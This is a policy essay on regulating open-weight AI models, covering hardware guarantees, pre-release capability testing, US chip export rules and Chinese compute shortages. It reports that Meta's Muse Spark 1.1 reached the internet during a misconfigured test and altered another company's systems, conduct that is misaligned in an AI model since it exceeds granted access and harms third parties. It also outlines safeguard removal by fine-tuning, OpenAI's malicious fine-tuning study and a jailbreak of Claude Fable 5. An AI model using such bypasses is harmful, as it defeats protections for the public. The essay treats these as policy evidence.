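Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access to open-weight models may move risk to places with less oversight. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, so downloading one is their main way to get capable AI that they can run themselves. If a government blocks downloads without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to use AI through informal channels, countries to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and customers to move to suppliers outside Western regulation. Auditors would then find it harder to see work that had been partly visible to them.

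The argument applies only where nobody provides a supervised alternative. Gomes thinks a government could keep much of the activity visible by subsidising access to monitored cloud services. He also accepts that licensing and export controls can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities.

The evidence for this displacement is fairly thin. Gomes cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Those employees were breaking company rules, so the survey is weak evidence of how people respond when a government restricts weights. Hugging Face grew to more than two million public models by 2025, but developers were free to publish weights throughout. The strongest example is a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May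 2025. The network evaded hardware controls, which are the kind Gomes wants governments to concentrate on.

A more direct case involves closed models. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, a group of US senators criticises the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. The senators argue that such unpredictable decisions give companies more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models. This is plausible, since a government cannot switch off a model that a company already has on its own servers. But an incentive is weaker evidence than a count of companies that switched to such models.

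Gomes's solution is to build rules into the chips that train and run models. His main example is FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a proposal to add a second processor to AI chips inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor could prove, for instance, that a developer used less than a certain amount of training compute, without revealing anything else about the model. Gomes treats hardware as one layer of protection, alongside software safeguards, public institutions and legal liability. He proposes three rules to begin with:

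1. Chips create a signed record of every training run above a compute threshold, which regulators set well below the frontier.
2. Models above a higher threshold, roughly at the current frontier, run only as registered copies on verified hardware, so that nobody can replicate them without authorisation.
3. Chips report to an oversight authority at regular intervals, and lose some of their capability if they miss a report.

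Gomes says these rules restrict neither what people can build nor how they deploy it, which is hard to reconcile with the second rule. If that rule covers open-weight models, it ends the open release of frontier models. If publishing the weights counts as authorising every copy, the rule has no effect on open models.

The rules would also miss much of the misuse that worries him. He cites experiments in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. Training runs that small fall far below any threshold for keeping records. Free programs such as Ollama also let people run compressed models on home computers, which would contain none of the new chips.

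Gomes admits that chips already in use would keep working for years without the new processor, and that the scheme needs the cooperation of Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC. He also admits that a government could use it to watch researchers or cut off political opponents. He therefore wants any shutdown to require approval from several parties, the scheme to be independently audited, and its rules to expire unless renewed. These safeguards address the fear of concentrated power, which his proposal would otherwise make worse. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues against restricting models, but it supports a control on inputs that is in some ways more intrusive than an export licence.

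### The comparison with encryption

In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption software. People copied the code abroad anyway, and the government dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. Gomes argues that model weights are more like encryption software than the centrifuges used to enrich uranium, because anyone with a file can copy it.

The comparison with encryption works for copying but much less well for production. One skilled programmer could write an encryption program on an ordinary computer using published mathematics, but nobody can train a frontier model that way. The failure to stop people from sharing encryption is therefore weak evidence about whether a government can stop a company from getting the chips to build a model. A delay may also be worth more with AI, because a good encryption method can stay useful for decades while a model soon falls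 behind its rivals. But falling behind does not make a model much less open to misuse, since one that could help someone make a biological weapon would still be dangerous years later.

Gomes is consistent in using the comparison to argue for hardware controls. The encryption controls are good evidence against trying to ban published weights, but poor evidence that chip controls fail.

But a hardware control failed in the same decade. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones, and planned for government agencies to hold the keys so that police could listen in with legal authority. Few people outside government bought it, because they could choose encryption without a government key, and the administration abandoned the plan. AI developers have fewer alternatives to Nvidia's chips than telephone buyers had to Clipper, so Gomes's scheme might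 do better at first. But if China or another country sells comparable chips without the extra processor, developers can avoid the scheme in the same way.

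## The case for judging each model by its tested abilities

Some writers think governments should regulate the finished model rather than the chips or data behind it. They argue that these inputs are only a stand-in for danger, and that officials can directly test whether a model could help someone break into a company's network. The same test would apply to open and closed models. Amodei also wants mandatory tests, but alongside limits on chips and distillation.

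Kimi K3 came near the top of general indexes, but direct tests gave a more specific picture of its abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's cyber abilities separately and published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, whereas the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

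The testers also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. Nobody could have predicted these results from K3's parameter count or its general scores. The results were only partly reassuring, since K3 could sometimes break into a weakly defended network on its own, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

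### Open models and the American review

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models in the United States. The process includes classified benchmarks and up to 30 days of government access before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order disclaims any power to require licences for developing or distributing models.

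In August the White House went through a draft framework for these reviews with several companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the draft covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defined neither term clearly. It also stated that it did not restrict open models after release. The White House did not plan to publish the framework (Forlini, 2026, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

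In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an article for Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy (2026) argues that leaving open models out of the review was a mistake. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks banning open models would be a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt them from safety reviews. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a security test, it reached the internet because a contractor had misconfigured the test, and it then altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy says that publishing them is a business decision and does not make the model less likely to attack someone else's systems.

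Testers can remove an open model's safeguards and measure what it does without them. This answers the usual objection that reviewing an open model is pointless because anyone can strip out its safeguards. MacCarthy instead answers that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning or distilling it, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. His answer is rather weak, because the operator of a closed model can watch for such attempts and close the account, and a distilled copy is a different and usually less capable model.

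### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers tested the larger one by trying to make it as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

They began by describing the attacker. They assumed a technically skilled group with good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The group could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but could do a lot of further training on a finished one. The researchers then worked through four steps:

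1. They removed the refusals. Using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, they rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities stayed intact.
2. They trained it in biology, with a web browser to look things up. Early trials showed that it was worst at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into published procedures for it to find.
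3. They trained another copy in hacking, on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. It could use a browser, but they blocked websites that contained the solutions.
4. They compared the results with o3 and, in biology, with three Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat.

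The biology training made a clear difference, partly because the model had stopped refusing. It scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and below o3 on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It was good at written questions but fell short of human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

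The hacking training hardly helped gpt-oss. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up too early, which extra hacking practice did not fix.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either area, even after this training, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

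One result supports testing models instead of inferring their abilities from training inputs. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets that it used to train gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues expected gpt-oss to do worse in biology than o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities and no such reduction, but it did about as well.

The study could have been wrong in either direction. The researchers did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated those models and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But they also had little specialised data, used simple software around the model, and did not put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss.

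Comparing a new model with those already available can also miss risk that builds up over many releases. If each new open model scores three points higher than the best one before it, no single release adds much, but ten of them add thirty points, which may be enough to cross a dangerous threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider a model's absolute level of risk as well as the risk it adds.

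### What happened next

*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have since appeared. OpenAI had assumed this would happen, so it does not discredit the test. A bigger problem for voluntary testing is that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. The three researchers also object that OpenAI judged its own model against its own framework. Outsiders helped with the tests, but nobody outside the company had a say in the decision.

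The results also quickly became outdated as a guide to open models in general. In 2025 neither model in OpenAI's hacking tests could finish a simulated network attack unaided, but by July 2026 K3 sometimes could. The simulations were different, so we can't calculate a rate of progress from the two results. Still, a government in 2026 could not have relied on a 2025 finding that open models were poor at hacking. Wallace and colleagues had written that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High level, and developers would then need new ways to release them safely.

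### From a test result to a decision

A test changes nothing unless someone acts on the result. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel work at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, and set out a system of tiered release in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). The more dangerous a model proves to be, the less access people would get:

| What testing finds | Who gets access |
|---|---|
| Low risk, as with most current models | Anyone can download the weights |
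| Risk above a set threshold, but clear scientific value | Only vetted researchers can download the weights, or they use the model in a closed environment without receiving them |
| No safe way to release it | Nobody outside the developer |

Özcan and colleagues borrow the middle tier from medicine, where databases such as UK Biobank give sensitive records only to approved researchers. Letting researchers use the model in a closed environment seems safer than the other option, letting them download the weights. If a thousand researchers have the weights, one careless or dishonest person is enough to make them public. A model in the middle tier is no longer open-weight in the ordinary sense, so the proposal would end open release for some of the most capable models. Özcan and colleagues accept this. They leave the hardest part, setting the thresholds, to government safety institutes.

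Under the simpler rule that Just Security proposes, only models that pass testing would have access to the American market, and regulators could withdraw a model if later tests found a flaw. The article mentions several candidates to run the tests, including an industry body modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers and a network of auditors supervised by CAISI. Just Security would prefer a neutral international agency whose findings all governments accepted. Withdrawal would be much less effective for open models than for closed ones, because people who had downloaded a model would keep their copies.

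Testing open and closed models "equally" can also mean two things. Testers can examine each model with its safeguards on, but then an open model may pass even though anyone can remove those safeguards a day later. Or they can examine each model as attackers will be able to use it, which gives the open model a harder test than the closed one. The second approach is the right one for safety, but it invites the complaint, which Brookings made about domestic rules in general, that regulation favours closed developers.

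### The order of June 2026

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic shows how much a government can do about a closed model after release. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

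The order came three days after the release, covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and led the company to switch both models off. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could write the same code, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the order did not affect. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. If it is correct, the government cut off a model without first running a proper test, which would have checked whether the ability was unusual.

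The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order treated remote use of a model as an export. But the department had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it authority over remote use. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

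Whether or not the order was legal, the government could adjust it once it was in force. On 26 June it let selected American organisations use Mythos again. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones, and said the classifier stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

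All of these steps depended on Anthropic controlling access to the model. If it had published Fable's weights on 9 June, it would have had no list of users from which to pick trusted ones, and anyone running a copy could have left out the new classifier. An official who wrongly blocks a closed model can restore it later, as happened here after three weeks, but cannot undo a wrongly approved release of open weights. Testing for open weights therefore has to happen before release and leave a larger margin for error.

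### Limits and replies

A testing law binds only developers within the government's jurisdiction. MacCarthy admits this, but thinks critics exaggerate how easily people could get a banned model. Most would need a site like Hugging Face to download it or a cloud company to run it, and American law applies to the American ones. His argument is more convincing for large models than small ones, because most criminals would have to rent the chips to run K3, whereas a small model runs on a home computer. They could still use foreign cloud companies.

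For developers abroad, MacCarthy relies on cooperation with China, and says Washington would gain some leverage by making access to the American market conditional on testing. That leverage may be real, since the National Law Review reports that Chinese models accounted for roughly 61% of the text processed in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a platform that passes customers' requests to different models. But OpenRouter is one platform, not the whole American market, and a developer that gives its weights away might accept losing some American customers.

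Tests can also miss abilities that people discover later, when they have better tools or training methods. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian MPs that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. A company with such doubts about a closed model can respond by monitoring its use, but with an open model it has to decide whether to publish despite them.

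Zhang proposes that developers state before testing what skills, money and time they assume an attacker has. Others could then see what passing the test means. For example, OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on computing, so its result is little evidence of what a government with a hundred times as much could do. Developers can also offer a model as a hosted service before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with K3 for eleven days. A longer interval would give outsiders more time to find problems while the developer could still withhold the weights.

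Another fair objection is that the cost of testing falls hardest on small teams. To imitate an attacker with a million-dollar budget, a tester may have to spend a similar amount and hire experts in biology and hacking. Governments could exempt weaker models, as Amodei proposes, perhaps by using a compute threshold, or pay public institutes to do the testing. The British and American institutes tested K3 themselves, so a developer does not need its own laboratory. For a full worst-case test, the institute would need the weights in order to retrain the model. That is a sensitive request for a closed developer, but a team about to publish its weights gives up little beyond a month's delay by sharing them with the institute first.

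## Do chip controls limit what open-model developers can build?

Chip controls act before a model exists, unlike capability tests, and matter only if they change which models developers can finish. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but until November 2026 Chinese companies that could not buy the best Nvidia chips could still rent them in other countries. This large gap weakens the critics' argument that the controls do not work because Chinese companies have kept publishing strong open-weight models.

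### The rules up to mid-2026

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued two rules to keep certain chips and supercomputer equipment out of China, because this technology could help modernise China's armed forces. Exporters have needed a licence to send an H100 there ever since. The rules restricted chips partly based on interconnect speed, which is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia then designed the H800, which calculated as fast as an H100 but had a slower interconnect, and sold it to China legally. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

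BIS closed that gap on 17 October 2023. It replaced its interconnect-speed measure with performance density, roughly a chip's computing power divided by its area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. It also extended the licensing requirement to 43 countries to stop dealers from sending chips to China through them. From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to supply the chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company planned to use them elsewhere, such as in Malaysia.

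None of this clearly covered renting chips. A Chinese company could pay a Malaysian data centre for time on chips that the data centre had bought lawfully, send its training data over the internet and download the finished weights. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity this way fell outside the export rules, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). By late 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were doing much of the training for their newest models in Singapore and Malaysia, according to The Independent Singapore's *China’s AI champions shift training to Southeast Asia* (2025). DeepSeek had less need to train abroad because it had built up a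 large stock of Nvidia chips before the restrictions tightened.

The AI Diffusion Rule might have ended this practice, but the government dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. BIS instead warned exporters to treat it as a red flag if a cloud provider wanted chips to train models for Chinese companies, because the models might serve weapons programmes or military intelligence (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). Companies continued to rent chips after this warning.

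In January 2026 the government relaxed the limits on direct sales. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse a licence to send advanced chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now consider applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies. It has the same TPP as the H100 but better memory. The exporter has to meet several conditions:

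- The chip is already on sale in the United States, and exports will not delay orders from American customers.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau stay at or below half of what American customers have received.
- An independent American laboratory checks the chip's performance before export.
- The buyer screens anyone who will use the chips remotely.

BIS kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies operating outside China. As a result, a Chinese developer had a better chance of getting a licence to buy H200s for use in Shanghai than in Singapore. It apparently needed no licence to rent them in Singapore.

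On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that the November 2023 licence requirement still applied to those foreign subsidiaries (Crowell & Moring, 2026). A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company, for example, still needed a licence to receive the chips. Exporters had been unsure because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement to another part of the regulations, and the government had then stopped enforcing that rule. BIS added that legitimate data centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had.

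### The rule on overseas data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally dealt with renting chips in a rule that it released in mid-November 2026 and that took effect on the 19th. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's new term for AI.) Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes a more direct passage from the rule about stopping companies from countries of concern from using American chips "to train advanced SI models".

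An exporter now needs a licence to send an advanced chip anywhere in the world if it knows that the chip will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The rule applies in the same way to companies from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. According to the National Law Review, it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or four racks of the GB300 system that Kratsios accused Moonshot of using in Thailand.

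A data centre operator also needs a licence to start renting more than the threshold to Chinese customers, even if the chips have been in the building for years, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer. Exporters therefore have to find out who their customers' customers are and who owns them. If an operator refuses to provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. A foreign company that rents chips to train a model on behalf of a Chinese one also counts as a Chinese customer. The only exception is for systems that do nothing but rank or suggest products and content, such as those in online shops.

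Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold face a licensing deadline of 17 February 2027. BIS repeated that date in guidance on 1 December and said it would review requests case by case, according to the broadcaster VOA (2026). The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad warns in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) that operators must have the licence by then and that a pending application is not enough. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January and could still change the threshold, but had not by early December.

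The same rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. American companies operating there are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where the exemption covers only companies that the government has approved in advance. Chinese firms will also find it harder to design their own chips and have a foreign factory make them.

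BIS used the rule to tighten its control on chips and formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule. The repeal removed the export classification that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for the weights of advanced models, and so ended BIS's control on finished weights.

The rule may not survive in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate chip rentals. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS now claims that its 2023 rules already required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, a claim that surprised many of the companies involved.

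Within days, and without waiting for a court ruling, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters article, attributes both reports to other newspapers.

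### What 750 chips can train

The threshold leaves Chinese developers free to rent a little computing power abroad without a licence. How good a model could they train with it? An H100 performs at most about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and developers typically get around 40% of that in practice. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so 750 chips perform about

750 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 2.56 × 10²² FLOP a day.

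At that rate, three training runs of different sizes would take:

| Training run | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024), reported at 2.8 million chip-hours | About 5 months |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | About 780 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10 years |

A Chinese company could therefore stay below the threshold and still train a model like DeepSeek-V3, one of the best open-weight models at the end of 2024. Training a model that needs 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be impractical, because competitors would have built better models long before the run finished.

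Better methods would shorten these times. Many developers now do much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which can double a chip's speed and cut the 780 days to about 390. If Moonshot's claim of 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute is right, a developer could match an older 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP model in about 310 days, even with 16-bit numbers. Switching to 8-bit numbers does not change a chip's TPP, because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, and better algorithms do not affect it either. Unless BIS lowers the threshold, developers can therefore build more capable models under it every year.

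A developer might also rent 700 H100s from each of several data centres. BIS adds up the chips in data centres that work together as a unified whole, so spreading one large training run across them would probably break the rule. Running separate jobs at each site might be allowed, and developers could use these for small experiments, generating training data, or some post-training, which needs less compute. AnJie Broad note that it is unclear from the rule's text whether BIS will count each customer's chips separately or add together the chips of all the Chinese customers at a data centre. Under the second reading, ten small Chinese startups with 80 H100s each would exceed the threshold, even though none of them could train a large model.

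The rule also does not cover Chinese companies that rent chips in American data centres, because it applies to chips that have left the United States, according to the National Law Review. Chinese companies are already looking for ways to use data centres in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious connection to China. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that these arrangements would be risky and that it would be hard to find clusters large enough to train new models (*China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, carried by the Hindustan Times).

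### Signs that chips are scarce

The newsletter ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is enough to train a strong model, for example one with K3's 104 billion active parameters on about 32 trillion tokens. But a cluster of 50,000 H100s could do the same work in about twelve days, so a developer with free access to chips would have little reason to stop there. The estimate is consistent with Chinese developers being short of chips, though they could instead have run out of money or chosen to use their compute for other things.

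Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because they lacked computing capacity. In mid-November DeepSeek began limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read, to free up chips for training. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers shortly after it released K3 in July, and in October it apologised for limiting use of an updated model. DeepSeek's decision is stronger evidence that a lack of chips is holding back development, because the company made its product worse in order to keep training. Moonshot's restrictions are weaker evidence, because any company can run short of chips when a new product is suddenly popular.

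Tencent, the Chinese technology company, made a similar complaint in public. Its president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the new rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the next versions of its models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad. Lau's statement deserves more weight than one from an unnamed source because companies don't like to tell investors that their products will be late.

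The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that rented overseas chips could make up about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. If all overseas renting stopped, a developer that lost a third of its chips would need nine months for a training job that used to take six. Some developers would lose far more than a third, and others almost nothing. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips.

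Reuters reported on two of these companies in late November, citing unnamed sources. Moonshot rents computing power to train its models and prefers overseas providers. It has released a major model about every six months (K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026). If it loses all its overseas computing, it expects the interval to grow to twelve months or more, because it could not find enough replacement capacity in China. One source estimated that Kimi K4 might then not appear until around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has been trying to rent more chips in Europe, though the rule applies there too, and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers whether it could train on their processors.

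Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters. One source said the new rule could push the release from the end of 2026 into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

These reports show what insiders expect the rule to do, not what it has done. The rule had been in force for about a week, and existing data centres could keep serving Chinese customers until February, so it is unlikely to explain why GLM-5.5 missed its original date. The source blamed that delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation. The forecast for K4 also assumes that Moonshot loses all its overseas computing, but BIS may grant some licences. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters' requests for comment, and the sources may have had reasons to exaggerate, such as persuading the Chinese government to provide more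 chips.

Even so, Tencent's president, the engineers and the sources close to Moonshot all describe a shortage that slows the training of new models. Kyle Chan, a China researcher at the Brookings Institution, also expects the rule to affect mainly the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, Chinese companies have built several large clusters from smuggled chips, including Blackwells, but these clusters fall far short of what the companies need for training.

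### How far behind open models are

Against this, Chinese open-weight models have stayed close to the best American ones throughout. Several organisations have measured the frontier lag, though they did not all measure the same thing:

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, February 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on prominent benchmarks | Under a year |
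| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and an American model of similar overall ability | About 6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, ability by ability | 4 to 7 months |

Epoch AI, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index, also finds a gap of months and not years.

The British institute and the *International AI Safety Report* compared open models with closed ones, wherever the developers were based. Comparing Chinese models with American ones, as CAISI did, is more useful for assessing chip controls on China. A strong open-weight model from Meta would shorten the lag between open and closed models, but it would not be evidence about Chinese access to chips. General benchmarks can also understate the gap in dangerous abilities, as K3's cyber test results showed.

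A lag of half a year is much shorter than the difference in chips would suggest. Suppose that one country has R times as much compute as another, and that improving methods make each chip g times as productive every year. If the two countries differ in nothing else, the one with fewer chips reaches the same level after

t = ln R ÷ ln g years.

The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in large AI clusters and China has about 15%, so R, the ratio of the two, is about 5. If better methods make chips three times as productive each year, the formula gives a lag of almost 18 months, but CAISI measured a lag of six to eight months. At the same rate of improvement, a six-month lag would require an R of about 1.7.

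This calculation is rough, and the yearly tripling is only an illustration, but it suggests that Chinese developers had some other way of keeping up. One likely explanation is the renting that BIS has now restricted, because figures that sort clusters by location count a Malaysian data centre as Malaysian even when Alibaba trains its models there. Chinese developers may also have used their chips more efficiently, copied published methods or distilled American models. The lag should grow after February 2027 if renting was a large part of the explanation, but the new rule will change little if it was not.

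### Better methods and Chinese chips

Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released in late November, is an example of the efficiency argument. Z.ai built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If the claim is true, Z.ai can improve its products while it waits for the compute to finish GLM-5.5. But the claim comes from Z.ai itself, and total parameter count is a poor guide to how much training compute the company saved. Z.ai also did not have to pretrain GLM-5.4 from scratch. The company is still training the much larger GLM-5.5, so it presumably does not believe that better design can fully replace size.

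Chinese-made chips are a more serious threat to the controls, because a developer that can train on them doesn't need Nvidia's. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. Z.ai has also worked with Huawei. Alibaba designs its own chips, and its chief executive called the newest one the most powerful in China. Tencent's president expects all Chinese developers to rely on domestic chips in the long run.

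Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest AI chip in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies want. It can't make enough because American export controls keep it from buying the best chipmaking equipment. Huawei has put many of these chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Epoch AI estimates that this site has only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the United States. The chips Huawei plans for 2027 will still be slower than Nvidia's best.

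Yet a national shortage need not stop the country's best-connected developer. If a Huawei chip does a third of the useful work of an H100, the 750,000 chips would equal 250,000 H100s. A developer that got a tenth of them into one cluster could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about four months, compared with more than ten years on 750 H100s. The hard part would be getting the chips while other companies in China want them to serve customers, and then keeping thousands of them working together for months without too many failures.

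Nobody has publicly shown that Huawei's chips can do this for a frontier model. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If DeepSeek succeeds with V5, other developers can follow, though Chan expects those that have already adapted their software to have a head start. He thinks the gap with American models will grow in the near term, but that the Chinese industry will become less vulnerable to American restrictions over time.

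The controls may push Chinese companies toward Chinese chips. A company that can rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia has little reason to put up with Huawei's immature software. Jensen Huang has long argued that the United States should keep China dependent on American chips for this reason. Defenders of the controls reply that Xi Jinping decided years ago to make China self-sufficient in chips and would do so whatever Washington did. They are probably right about the government's intentions. But Moonshot is planning to approach Chinese chipmakers now that it may lose access to American chips, which suggests that the controls affect individual companies' choices.

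### The lag without controls

We can't tell from a six-month lag whether chip controls have worked, because nobody knows how long the lag would have been without them. Chinese companies have excellent engineers and plenty of electricity, so with as many chips as they wanted, they might have caught up with American companies or overtaken them. In that case, the controls account for the whole lag. But the companies might still have been six months behind, because it takes about that long to learn from someone else's model and build a similar one, in which case the controls achieved nothing.

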